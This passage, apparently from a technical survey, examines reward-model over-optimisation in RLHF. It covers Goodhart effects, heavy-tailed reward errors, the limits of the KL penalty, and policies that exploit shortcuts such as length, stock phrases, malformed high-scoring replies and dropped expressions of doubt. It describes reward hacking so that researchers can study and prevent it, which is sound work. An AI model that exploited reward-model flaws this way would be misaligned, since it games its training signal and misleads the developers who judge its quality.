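A growing error in the reward model's scores is not enough to make quality fall. Quality fell in the example because the highest-scoring summaries were worse than the plain ones. If an apologetic summary had a true quality of 1.2 instead of 0, its score of 2 would still be too high, but the average quality would rise in every round and reach 1.14 after the fifth.

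Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) name the two situations in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates this distinction to the one between interpolation and extrapolation.

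In the regressional case, the reward model's error is independent normal noise, which overstates gains in quality but doesn't reverse them. If the noise and quality have equal variance, a developer could correct for the overstatement by halving every gain. Halving wouldn't change which reply scores highest, so it wouldn't change what training aims for.

The score becomes a poorer guide to quality among the highest-scoring replies. The correlation between score and quality in this case is 0.71 across all replies, about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, and about 0.22 among the top 0.01%. Yet the average quality in these top groups is 1.9 and 2.8 standard deviations above the mean for all replies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, with normal noise, the correlation goes to zero as the score cutoff rises, but extremely slowly.

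Errors with a different distribution can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if quality has upper and lower limits and the error is exponentially distributed, quality plateaus as the cut-off score rises. Each additional point of error is then rarer by the same factor, however large the error already is. Raising the cut-off by a point therefore removes the same proportion of good and mediocre candidates, and the mix among those left stops changing.

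If the error has a heavier tail, such as a power law, very high scores come mostly from very large errors, and the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring replies can become negative. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when an independent error has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average quality of replies scoring above a cut-off eventually returns to the starting model's average as the cut-off rises. If the tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the cut-off.

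Heavy-tailed noise could therefore produce a curve that rises and falls, but there are two reasons to doubt that it explains over-optimisation. First, Kwa and colleagues found that an open reward model with 7 billion parameters gave 16,000 replies from a chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed rather than heavy-tailed. This evidence is indirect, because they measured scores and not errors, and the same model's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Second, if the error is independent of quality, a better reply is always at least as likely to clear the cut-off as a worse one, so selection cannot push average quality below its starting level. Independent noise therefore can't explain why the most heavily optimised policy in Stiennon and colleagues' study wrote misspelled, obscene summaries that were plainly worse than a fine-tuned model's.

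Errors that depend on the kind of reply can explain such a fall. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways these errors arise. A learned rule may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship may change, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument can measure reliably. Gao and colleagues give an example of a rule that is too simple. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and training against it will then lengthen answers past the point where it helps.

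*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* links the two kinds of error to the constants in its formula for the gold score. Regressional Goodhart reduces a, the initial rate of improvement, while extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for b, which bends the curve down. The paper interprets the fall in b for larger reward models as greater robustness on unfamiliar replies. This interpretation fits the curves, but the paper did not measure how the error on individual replies changed as those replies became less familiar.

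### Why more of the same comparisons may not help

Ackermann and colleagues argue that even unlimited comparisons from the reference model may not solve the problem. Their argument applies to a reward model that cannot represent the raters' preferences exactly and so must trade accuracy on some replies for accuracy on others.

Suppose that the quality of a summary rises with length up to 40 words and falls after that, and that the reward model can only learn a straight line. If nearly all the summaries in the data have between 20 and 30 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, whereas a line fitted to summaries of 45 to 55 words would slope downwards. Collecting more comparisons of the shorter summaries would only give a more precise estimate of the upward slope. The reference model does occasionally write a 50-word summary, but too rarely to change the fit.

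The reward model's parameters that best fit the starting model's replies are not necessarily those that best fit the current policy's replies. Ackermann and colleagues note that the two sets of parameters typically coincide only at the first training step. After that, the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy, generally has an error that more data cannot remove.

The argument fails if the network can represent the raters' preferences exactly. A language model gives every possible reply some probability, so unlimited data would cover all of them, and a flexible enough network could fit the raters' preferences on all of them at once. Real reward models probably can't do this, but a large one may come close, so we can't tell from the theory how large the effect is.

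Ackermann and colleagues first demonstrate this on a toy problem, where an action is a point in a square and the true reward is a surface with many peaks and valleys. The starting policy picks points around the centre, and the reward model, a network with only four hidden units, learned from pairs of those points. At first it ranked pairs from the policy accurately. As PPO moved the policy, the reward model's accuracy on newly sampled pairs dropped quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. Such a small network was almost certain to fail somewhere on this surface, so the demonstration shows the mechanism clearly but is weak evidence about large reward models.

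### Reweighting the old comparisons

Their remedy, off-policy corrected reward modelling, retrains the reward model on the existing comparisons and gives more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. The weight of a pair of replies A and B is

w = π_now(A) · π_now(B) / (π_ref(A) · π_ref(B))

The raters' judgment of a given pair does not depend on which model wrote the pair, so the formula leaves that judgment out. Both models can compute the probabilities of the old replies, and the method needs no new labels. In the two-dimensional problem, Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 200,000 samples, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages.

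The method's weakness is that a few comparisons can carry most of the total weight. In the example with four kinds of summary, apologetic summaries are 72 times as common after five rounds as at the start. A comparison of two apologetic summaries therefore gets a weight of about 5,200, while a comparison of two plain ones gets about 0.23. Out of 100,000 comparisons, only about ten would pair two apologetic summaries, but those ten would carry just over half of the total weight. The comparisons that could correct the error pair an apologetic summary with a plain one, and there would be about 1,160 of them. If apologies had started at one in 100,000 summaries instead of one in 100, there would be only about one such comparison, which would not be reliable evidence at any weight.

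Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that captures this. With high probability, the retrained model's expected loss on the current policy's replies exceeds the best achievable loss by no more than

W · (4R + C · √((2/N) · ln(2/δ)))

Here W is the largest possible weight, N is the number of comparisons, C is the largest loss on one comparison, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and R is a measure of the network's flexibility that shrinks as N grows. If R shrinks like 1/√N, offsetting a tenfold increase in W takes 100 times as many comparisons.

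For language models, weights quickly become unmanageable. If each token of a 50-token summary becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole summary becomes about 9,100 times as likely, and a pair of such summaries gets a weight of about 83 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights in their language-model experiments by mixing a tenth of the new distribution into the denominator, which caps each weight at 10, and then raising the result to the power of 0.001.

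An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons and judged the results. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short everyday requests. The corrected method retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. The percentages show how often the gold model preferred the policy's reply to the dataset's reference reply.

| Task and policy | Fine-tuned only | PPO | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
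|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (with GRPO) | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Requests, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Requests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The corrected method beat standard training in every row, but the gains on everyday requests were small, and only the first row averages more than one run (three). Training the smallest summarisation model took 653 minutes with the corrected method and 549 with PPO. The corrected method also did better when GPT-4.1 nano, a language model, replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, while the corrected method won 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three. No people rated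 the outputs.

It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement, because at each stage Ackermann and colleagues also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy and reset the value function. In a separate single run of the smallest summarisation model, PPO had a win rate of 59.6% and the two-stage method 68.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, which is most of the two-stage method's gain over PPO. With three stages, the method reached 71.7%.

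The flattening is another reason to think the experiments support the complete procedure better than they support the distribution-shift theory behind it. Raised to the power of 0.001, a capped weight of 10 becomes 1.002 and a weight of one in a million becomes about 0.986, so the retrained reward model learned from almost equally weighted comparisons. Without the cap, larger exponents did not consistently help. Exponents of 0.001 and 0.01 both gave a win rate of 74.3%, while 0.003 gave 70.0% and 0.03 gave 72.2%. The published comparisons do not include a run that retrained the reward model with exactly equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting.

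### Reward models that hold up on new replies

Reward models do not always fail on unfamiliar replies. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on a judge model's estimates of the probability that each answer was correct. The tasks had an answer key, which the judge never saw, so the researchers could check all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The error did not grow, although the policy's answers kept changing and became longer.

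This is a counterexample to the conclusion that the average error must grow, but the experiment made it easier for the reward to stay accurate. A correct answer remains correct however the policy phrases it, whereas an unfamiliar style can change how good a summary or story is. The optimisation was also weaker than it looks, because the policy wrote eight answers to each question and in 57% of the groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong, leaving almost no difference to reward.

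A hundred steps may also be too few. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much longer runs on open-ended requests, using a preference model that scores replies along several dimensions. It compares training with and without a controller that shifts weight away from any dimension that begins to dominate the training signal. Through the first pass over the data, the two versions stayed within a point of each other in length-adjusted win rate. Between the second and fifth passes, the version without the controller lost 9.35 points with a 2-billion-parameter preference model and 8.10 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The version with the controller kept improving, so long training need not cause a decline.

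PPO also needs more from a reward model than good performance on new replies in general. The reward model in the invented example scored 98% of the starting policy's summaries correctly, and it would have done equally well on new posts. After five rounds it was wrong about 72% of the policy's summaries, because training had pushed the policy towards the one kind that the model overrated. A developer can detect this only by checking the scores against an independent judgment of the current policy's replies, and repeating the check as training continues. The check takes little effort with an answer key, but in a subjective domain people have to read and rate the replies each time.

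## What the KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The KL penalty needs no human ratings of the policy's replies during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a guard against policies that exploit the reward model's errors.

### The case for staying close

If the policy's replies resemble those in the reward model's training data, the scores should be about as reliable as they were on held-out comparisons.

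Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this argument into a theorem. Let c be the correlation between proxy reward and true reward across the reference model's replies, and measure each gain over the reference model in standard deviations. If c is positive, then

true gain ≥ (1/c) · (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²))

χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's replies, minus 1. If the proxy gain is larger than the square-root term, the true reward must have risen. A higher correlation allows more drift. The theorem holds even if the reward model is wildly wrong about replies that the reference model almost never writes. But it measures drift by the chi-squared divergence, which rises much more than KL when a rare reply becomes common.

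### The best policy under the penalty

A short derivation shows why the exponential reweighting described earlier gives the best policy. For a single prompt, write the reweighted policy as

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the penalised reward and averaging over the policy's replies leaves

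penalised reward = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward model's score into a true part and a spurious part. The optimal policy under the KL penalty depends on the exponential of the score, so each part multiplies a reply's probability by its own factor. Changing the penalty's weight, β, strengthens or weakens both factors together, so no value of β removes the effect of the spurious part while keeping the improvement from the true part.

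In an invented example, the reference model writes ordinary replies with probability 0.8, good replies with probability 0.2, and malformed replies one time in a million. The reward model correctly scores ordinary replies 0 and good replies 1, but it scores malformed replies 5 when their true value is −1.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Malformed | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
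| 1 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.01% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 34.8% | 64.3% | 0.96% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.35 | 13.6% | 59.2% | 27.2% | 1.95 | 0.32 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.4% | 23.6% | 73.0% | 3.89 | −0.49 | 9.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 97.6% | 4.90 | −0.95 | 13.4 |

Halving the KL penalty coefficient β from 1 to 0.5 appears to help, since true value peaks at about 0.66 when β is near 0.45. Halving β again, to 0.25, produces a policy whose replies are almost all malformed.

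The collapse is sudden because β appears inside an exponent. The formula multiplies the weight of a malformed reply by exp(5/β), and halving β squares that factor. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million reply is still rare. At β = 0.25 it is about 485 million.

A policy that wrote only malformed replies would have a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. At β = 0.5 the penalty would be 6.9 points, more than the 5 points the reward model gives such replies. At β = 0.25 it would be only 3.5. Making malformed replies rarer in the reference model helps little, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. If they were a thousand times rarer, they would overtake good replies at a β of about 0.21 instead of 0.33.

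A KL divergence of 13.4 nats is not unusual, since Stiennon and colleagues' successful summarisation policies were at 14 and 18 nats. A divergence of about 14 nats is therefore compatible with very good replies and with almost entirely malformed ones. The chi-squared divergence is a clearer warning sign in the example, rising from about 93 at β = 0.5 to about 950,000 at β = 0.25. The correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference model's replies is 0.9999, so Laidlaw's theorem guarantees an improvement at β = 0.5 but not at β = 0.25.

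PPO may never reach the optimal policy given by the formula, because it learns only from replies it samples. If malformed replies stayed at one in a million, a run of a million summaries would contain one on average. At β = 0.05, the value in the summarisation run described earlier, the optimal policy in the example would almost always write malformed replies. When PPO gives good results with such a weak penalty, this may be partly because training ended before the policy got close to that optimum, or because PPO never sampled the worst replies.

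### The penalty in training

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and tracked the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and penalised policies scored no higher than unpenalised ones at the same KL divergence. The penalty therefore didn't steer training towards better replies. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done.

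At a given distance, the penalised policies reached higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two, and the team left it out of their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. They also noticed that PPO's own limit on each step, which slows drift indirectly, seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

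Even if a KL penalty only acts like early stopping, it is useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy's true reward was 16.37. Without a penalty, the median over five runs fell by about seven points to 9.16. With a KL penalty, the median was 16.81, a gain of only 0.44 over the reference policy.

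Those figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward of those the team tried. In a subjective domain, a developer would need human ratings to find that strength. The experiment doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the figure of 9.16 comes from a policy that had already over-optimised. An earlier version of that policy might have done as well as the penalised one.

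*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a faulty proxy but does not repair it. It adds that some recent large training runs succeed with no KL penalty at all. But its PPO example uses rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, so it is weak evidence about learned rewards for summaries or stories.

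### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a small KL divergence can guarantee a good outcome when the reward is wrong. They write the score as true quality plus an error, and their answer depends on how often extreme values occur.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, exp(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

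Their first theorem shows that any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean can be changed so that its mean is as high as one likes and its KL divergence from the original is as close to zero as one likes. To prove this, they choose a very high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. The mean then rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)), which goes to zero as t grows because the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

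Suppose the original policy scores above x with probability 1/x³, and the altered policy exceeds a threshold t with probability c/t, where c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the altered policy exceeds it 1% of the time, the average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the altered policy exceeds it once in 100,000 replies. The average again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the original policy scored above x with probability exp(−x) instead, the average would rise by about 10 and the KL divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold.

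The second theorem covers the light-tailed case, where a limit on KL also limits how far the average can rise. The third extends the first to language models. It assumes that each token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished reply, as in ordinary RLHF. None of the three requires the error to be independent of quality.

If errors make the reward model's scores heavy-tailed while true quality is light-tailed, some policies can get extremely high proxy reward and stay very close to the reference model in KL divergence, yet write replies that are no better on average than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

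A fourth theorem describes a favourable case, in which the true quality of the best penalised policy rises without limit as β goes to zero. The theorem assumes that error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, that scores vary continuously, and that quality has no upper limit.

The first and third theorems prove that bad policies exist, not that PPO will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training unfolds, and that a bounded reward would rule the problem out. They think the problem is likely when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. Using a toy model, they argue that once the average score is very high, a policy with a fixed KL limit gains more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from keeping its other replies good. More recent theory has not settled the question. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement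 Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with a KL penalty and an imperfect reward, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for a chat model's replies were roughly normally distributed, which points to the light-tailed case. They also found no sign of a heavy tail in those scores using the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for how quickly a tail shrinks. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model's scores for random strings of tokens looked light-tailed too.

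Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the team also searched for the token sequences that the larger model would score highest. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out more exploitable ones.

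Li, Qian and Mou (2026) found a similar result with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, they sampled 5,000 completions for each of several partly written answers and scored them. The bulk of the scores was often irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Their examples come from a competition mathematics problem, and a reward model may behave differently on stories or counselling replies.

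Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, therefore had to create heavy tails artificially to test the theory. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, kept the KL penalty at β = 1, and raised the size of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of replies but makes extreme scores far more extreme. A stronger reward model not used in training supplied the gold score. With the altered rewards, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model, while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

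The experiment shows that the KL penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, but it gives no evidence that ordinary reward models produce such rewards. It also shows that accurate ranking is not enough to make a reward model safe to optimise, since every version of the reward ranked replies identically. The size of the scores also matters, because the optimal policy depends on their exponentials.

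### Light-tailed errors that still do harm

The evidence so far suggests that reward-model scores are mostly light-tailed in PPO as developers use it. Light tails would be reassuring if the reward model's errors were independent of quality, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are, and think the dependence between them is why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. In the example with malformed replies, the errors are bounded and therefore light-tailed, but they still do harm because they occur only on the worst replies.

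Even reward-model errors that average zero at every level of quality can undo the benefit of selecting for high scores. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. For replies within one standard deviation of average quality, the errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4. The reward model scores all other replies exactly right. Nearly all the very highest scores then go to middling replies with large positive errors, so the average quality of the selected replies returns to zero, the average for all replies, as the cut-off rises.

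Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a stronger result for best-of-n sampling. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed and their spread is greatest for the worst replies, the quality of the selected reply approaches the worst possible as n grows. They simulated six settings in which the spread shrank as quality rose, and in four of them quality clearly began to fall. In one of those four, the proxy still ranked replies with an accuracy of 0.83.

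Something like this occurs in practice. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that correct answers to mathematics problems had higher average scores than incorrect ones, but that the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. Most of the highest-scoring answers can then be incorrect. Failures seem to be less common than this pattern suggests. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model in a public collection with 32 answers per prompt. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger sample rarely made the answers worse, and did so only in code generation. But all of these tasks have checkable answers, and choosing among 32 samples is much weaker optimisation than a long PPO run.

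### Penalties that grow faster

If the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from making rare replies common, a developer could strengthen it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) proposes adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL one, because the chi-squared divergence limits how much a reward model's average error can grow between the reference model's replies and the policy's. If R is the range of the scores and β is the penalty's weight, the best policy under KL alone can make a reply up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. Adding the chi-squared term lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β.

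For the example with R = 5 and β = 0.25, those limits are about 485 million and 21. Under the combined penalty, fewer than one in 50,000 replies would be malformed, and the average true value would be 0.57 instead of −0.95. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise that average to 0.98, whereas the KL penalty alone can't raise it above 0.66 at any β. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a separate case in which the KL penalty fails at every β. But their guarantees don't automatically apply to PPO, because their algorithm is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

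Some researchers disagree about how best to strengthen the penalty. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, also consider DPO's built-in KL term too weak. They give an example with three possible replies and a single comparison, in which the first reply beats the second. A policy trained with DPO can satisfy that comparison by never writing the second reply, and can then write the third, which is the worst, half the time. They propose also training the policy to imitate good replies. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that this can fail too, unless the set of possible policies is convex, which it is not for language models.

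In training, the advantage of faster-growing penalties is less clear. Laidlaw and colleagues reached a true reward of 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with KL. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), although the chi-squared runs varied less. Zhang and colleagues replaced KL with Rényi divergences, which put more weight on large probability ratios. The gold score then levelled off instead of collapsing as it had under KL. But at the orders they used, a Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, and they kept β at 1 throughout, so part of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty overall.

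All these penalties depend on how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write a given reply. They protect best against failures that start out very rare, and much less against common behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. If one in five of the reference model's replies is too long, a policy that writes only overlong replies can have a KL divergence of just 1.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 4. Changing a single word can also ruin a reply while barely increasing the KL divergence.

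## What policies learn to exploit: length, stock phrases and repeated themes

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with quality in the preference data but does not produce it. For example, careful answers tend to be longer, so raters who choose the careful answer often choose the longer one. A reward model can then predict many of their choices by scoring longer answers higher. When a policy trains against those scores, lengthening an answer raises its reward whether or not the extra words are useful.

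### How shortcuts differ from errors on unfamiliar replies

A reward model may misjudge an unfamiliar reply because its training data contained nothing similar. It can also misjudge a familiar one by relying on a shortcut, a correlation in the training data that helps it predict the raters' choices. Held-out comparisons from the same source contain the same correlation, so the shortcut can even improve the model's test accuracy.

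Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, demonstrated the problem with Sudoku, where a program can check whether a grid is valid. They trained a small classifier on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. But 500 of the grids labelled valid were actually invalid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did. The classifier correctly classified 99.3% of new grids from the same source, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tested.

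The team then trained a generator to complete partly filled grids, with the classifier's output as the reward. They used a simpler algorithm than PPO, with a KL penalty. About 85% of the generator's grids soon ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A generator that only learned to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right. The mislabelled grids made up 0.05% of the data, too few to harm imitation much, but reinforcement learning made their pattern the usual output.

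Real shortcuts are rarely so clear-cut, but a policy can still learn to use a weak one often. Suppose that raters choose a reply that opens with "Okay" over an otherwise similar one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that opening adds about 0.2 to the reward. With β at 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of an "Okay" opening by e⁴, or about 55. If the reference model opens 2% of its replies with "Okay", the best policy does so in 53% of its replies.

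The reward model in this example correctly predicts a real but mild preference. But the raters judged one pair at a time, and a person who reads "Okay" at the start of every other reply may find it irritating. A score for a single reply can't measure how repetition across many replies affects the reader.

A shortcut can also lead a policy to write replies unlike those in its training data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models on dialogues in which the preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. The trained models' replies were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data. The small difference in length pushed the policy towards longer replies, past the lengths at which the comparisons could show whether more words helped. The experiment used DPO, so it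 supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how much PPO would lengthen replies.

Park and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between length and KL divergence. Their models with a looser KL constraint and a separate length penalty moved further from the reference model than tightly constrained models did, but wrote replies that were about as short and that a GPT-4 judge preferred more often. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure of how much a policy exploits a particular shortcut.

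### Length as the only reward

In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments, length explained only a small part of the raters' preference for the trained policies. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length had a much larger effect in three other settings. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on general questions with human preferences (WebGPT), technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with synthetic preferences (RLCD).

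To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, one study grouped replies by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared scores before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores at a given length, and the rest came from longer replies.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. A reply of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1 and a reply of 78 tokens gets 0.5, whatever they contain. The table compares policies trained on this reward to standard PPO and to a baseline that samples eight replies from the fine-tuned model and keeps the longest. The win rates are against the fine-tuned model.

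| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after standard PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only PPO | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The judges were simulated raters built on OpenAI's models, and they may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, replies from length-only PPO had a higher win rate than the longest of eight replies, even though they were shorter, averaging 118 tokens against 141. The same happened on RLCD, so length-only PPO must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to add description instead. When they removed the penalty, the win rate of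 length-only PPO fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

According to these judges, the learned reward models added almost nothing to what a crude length target could achieve. The experiment doesn't show over-optimisation, because the win rates went up. Optimising for a shortcut such as length can improve outputs for a while if it also increases some of the quality that the shortcut correlates with.

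Human raters preferred longer answers much less strongly than the reward models did. On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the correlation between length and reward-model score among replies to the same prompt was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this stronger preference to a small set of easy examples. The reward models remained unsure about most comparisons, and their confident predictions, including many wrong ones, usually favoured the longer answer. The WebGPT reward model, which was 61.5% accurate, had learned little besides length.

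Changes to PPO didn't solve the problem. The team tried a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, rescaled rewards and omitting long outputs from the updates. The policies still wrote longer replies than the fine-tuned model, and none of them beat standard PPO. Some runs with a length penalty didn't raise the reward.

Balancing the comparisons, so that longer and shorter replies won equally often by similar margins, had mixed results. On Stack, the policy's replies shrank to 148 tokens and beat those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

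### What happened when developers corrected for length

Length inflation remains a problem with newer models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO and a reward model. The model's average reply on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. But training with rescaled rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the score from 77.2 to 92.8. Unlike the gains that Singhal and colleagues measured on WebGPT, this improvement didn't depend on longer replies.

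Length bias is hard to remove from a reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several reward models trained to ignore length, and the best still had a correlation of 0.468 between score and length. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative.

Other reward models now penalise length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. For each question they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. Padding raised the correct answers' average length from 171 words to 477. A reward model without length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without padding. An older model did so more often when the correct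 answer was padded. Several leading models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, did so less often. They sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one, although padding is a much smaller fault than a wrong answer.

Correcting the reward for one feature can also move the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. With the heaviest penalty, the average reply fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Without the length penalty, GRPO left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels,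 so the penalty caused the change.

A likely reason is that expressions of doubt add words, so a policy can reduce its length penalty by leaving them out. Reward models also tend to score answers lower when they express doubt. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Shorter replies also leave less room to work towards an answer, which may have contributed to the lower trivia accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

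Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce bias in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. They also prove that tests on a fixed set of replies cannot establish this. Their proof constructs four cases that differ only in the reference model. The reward model, the correction and the results on the test replies are the same in all four, but the correction succeeds in one case and makes true quality worse in another. To distinguish these cases, a developer has to examine replies from the optimised policies and measure other features as well as the one the correction targets.

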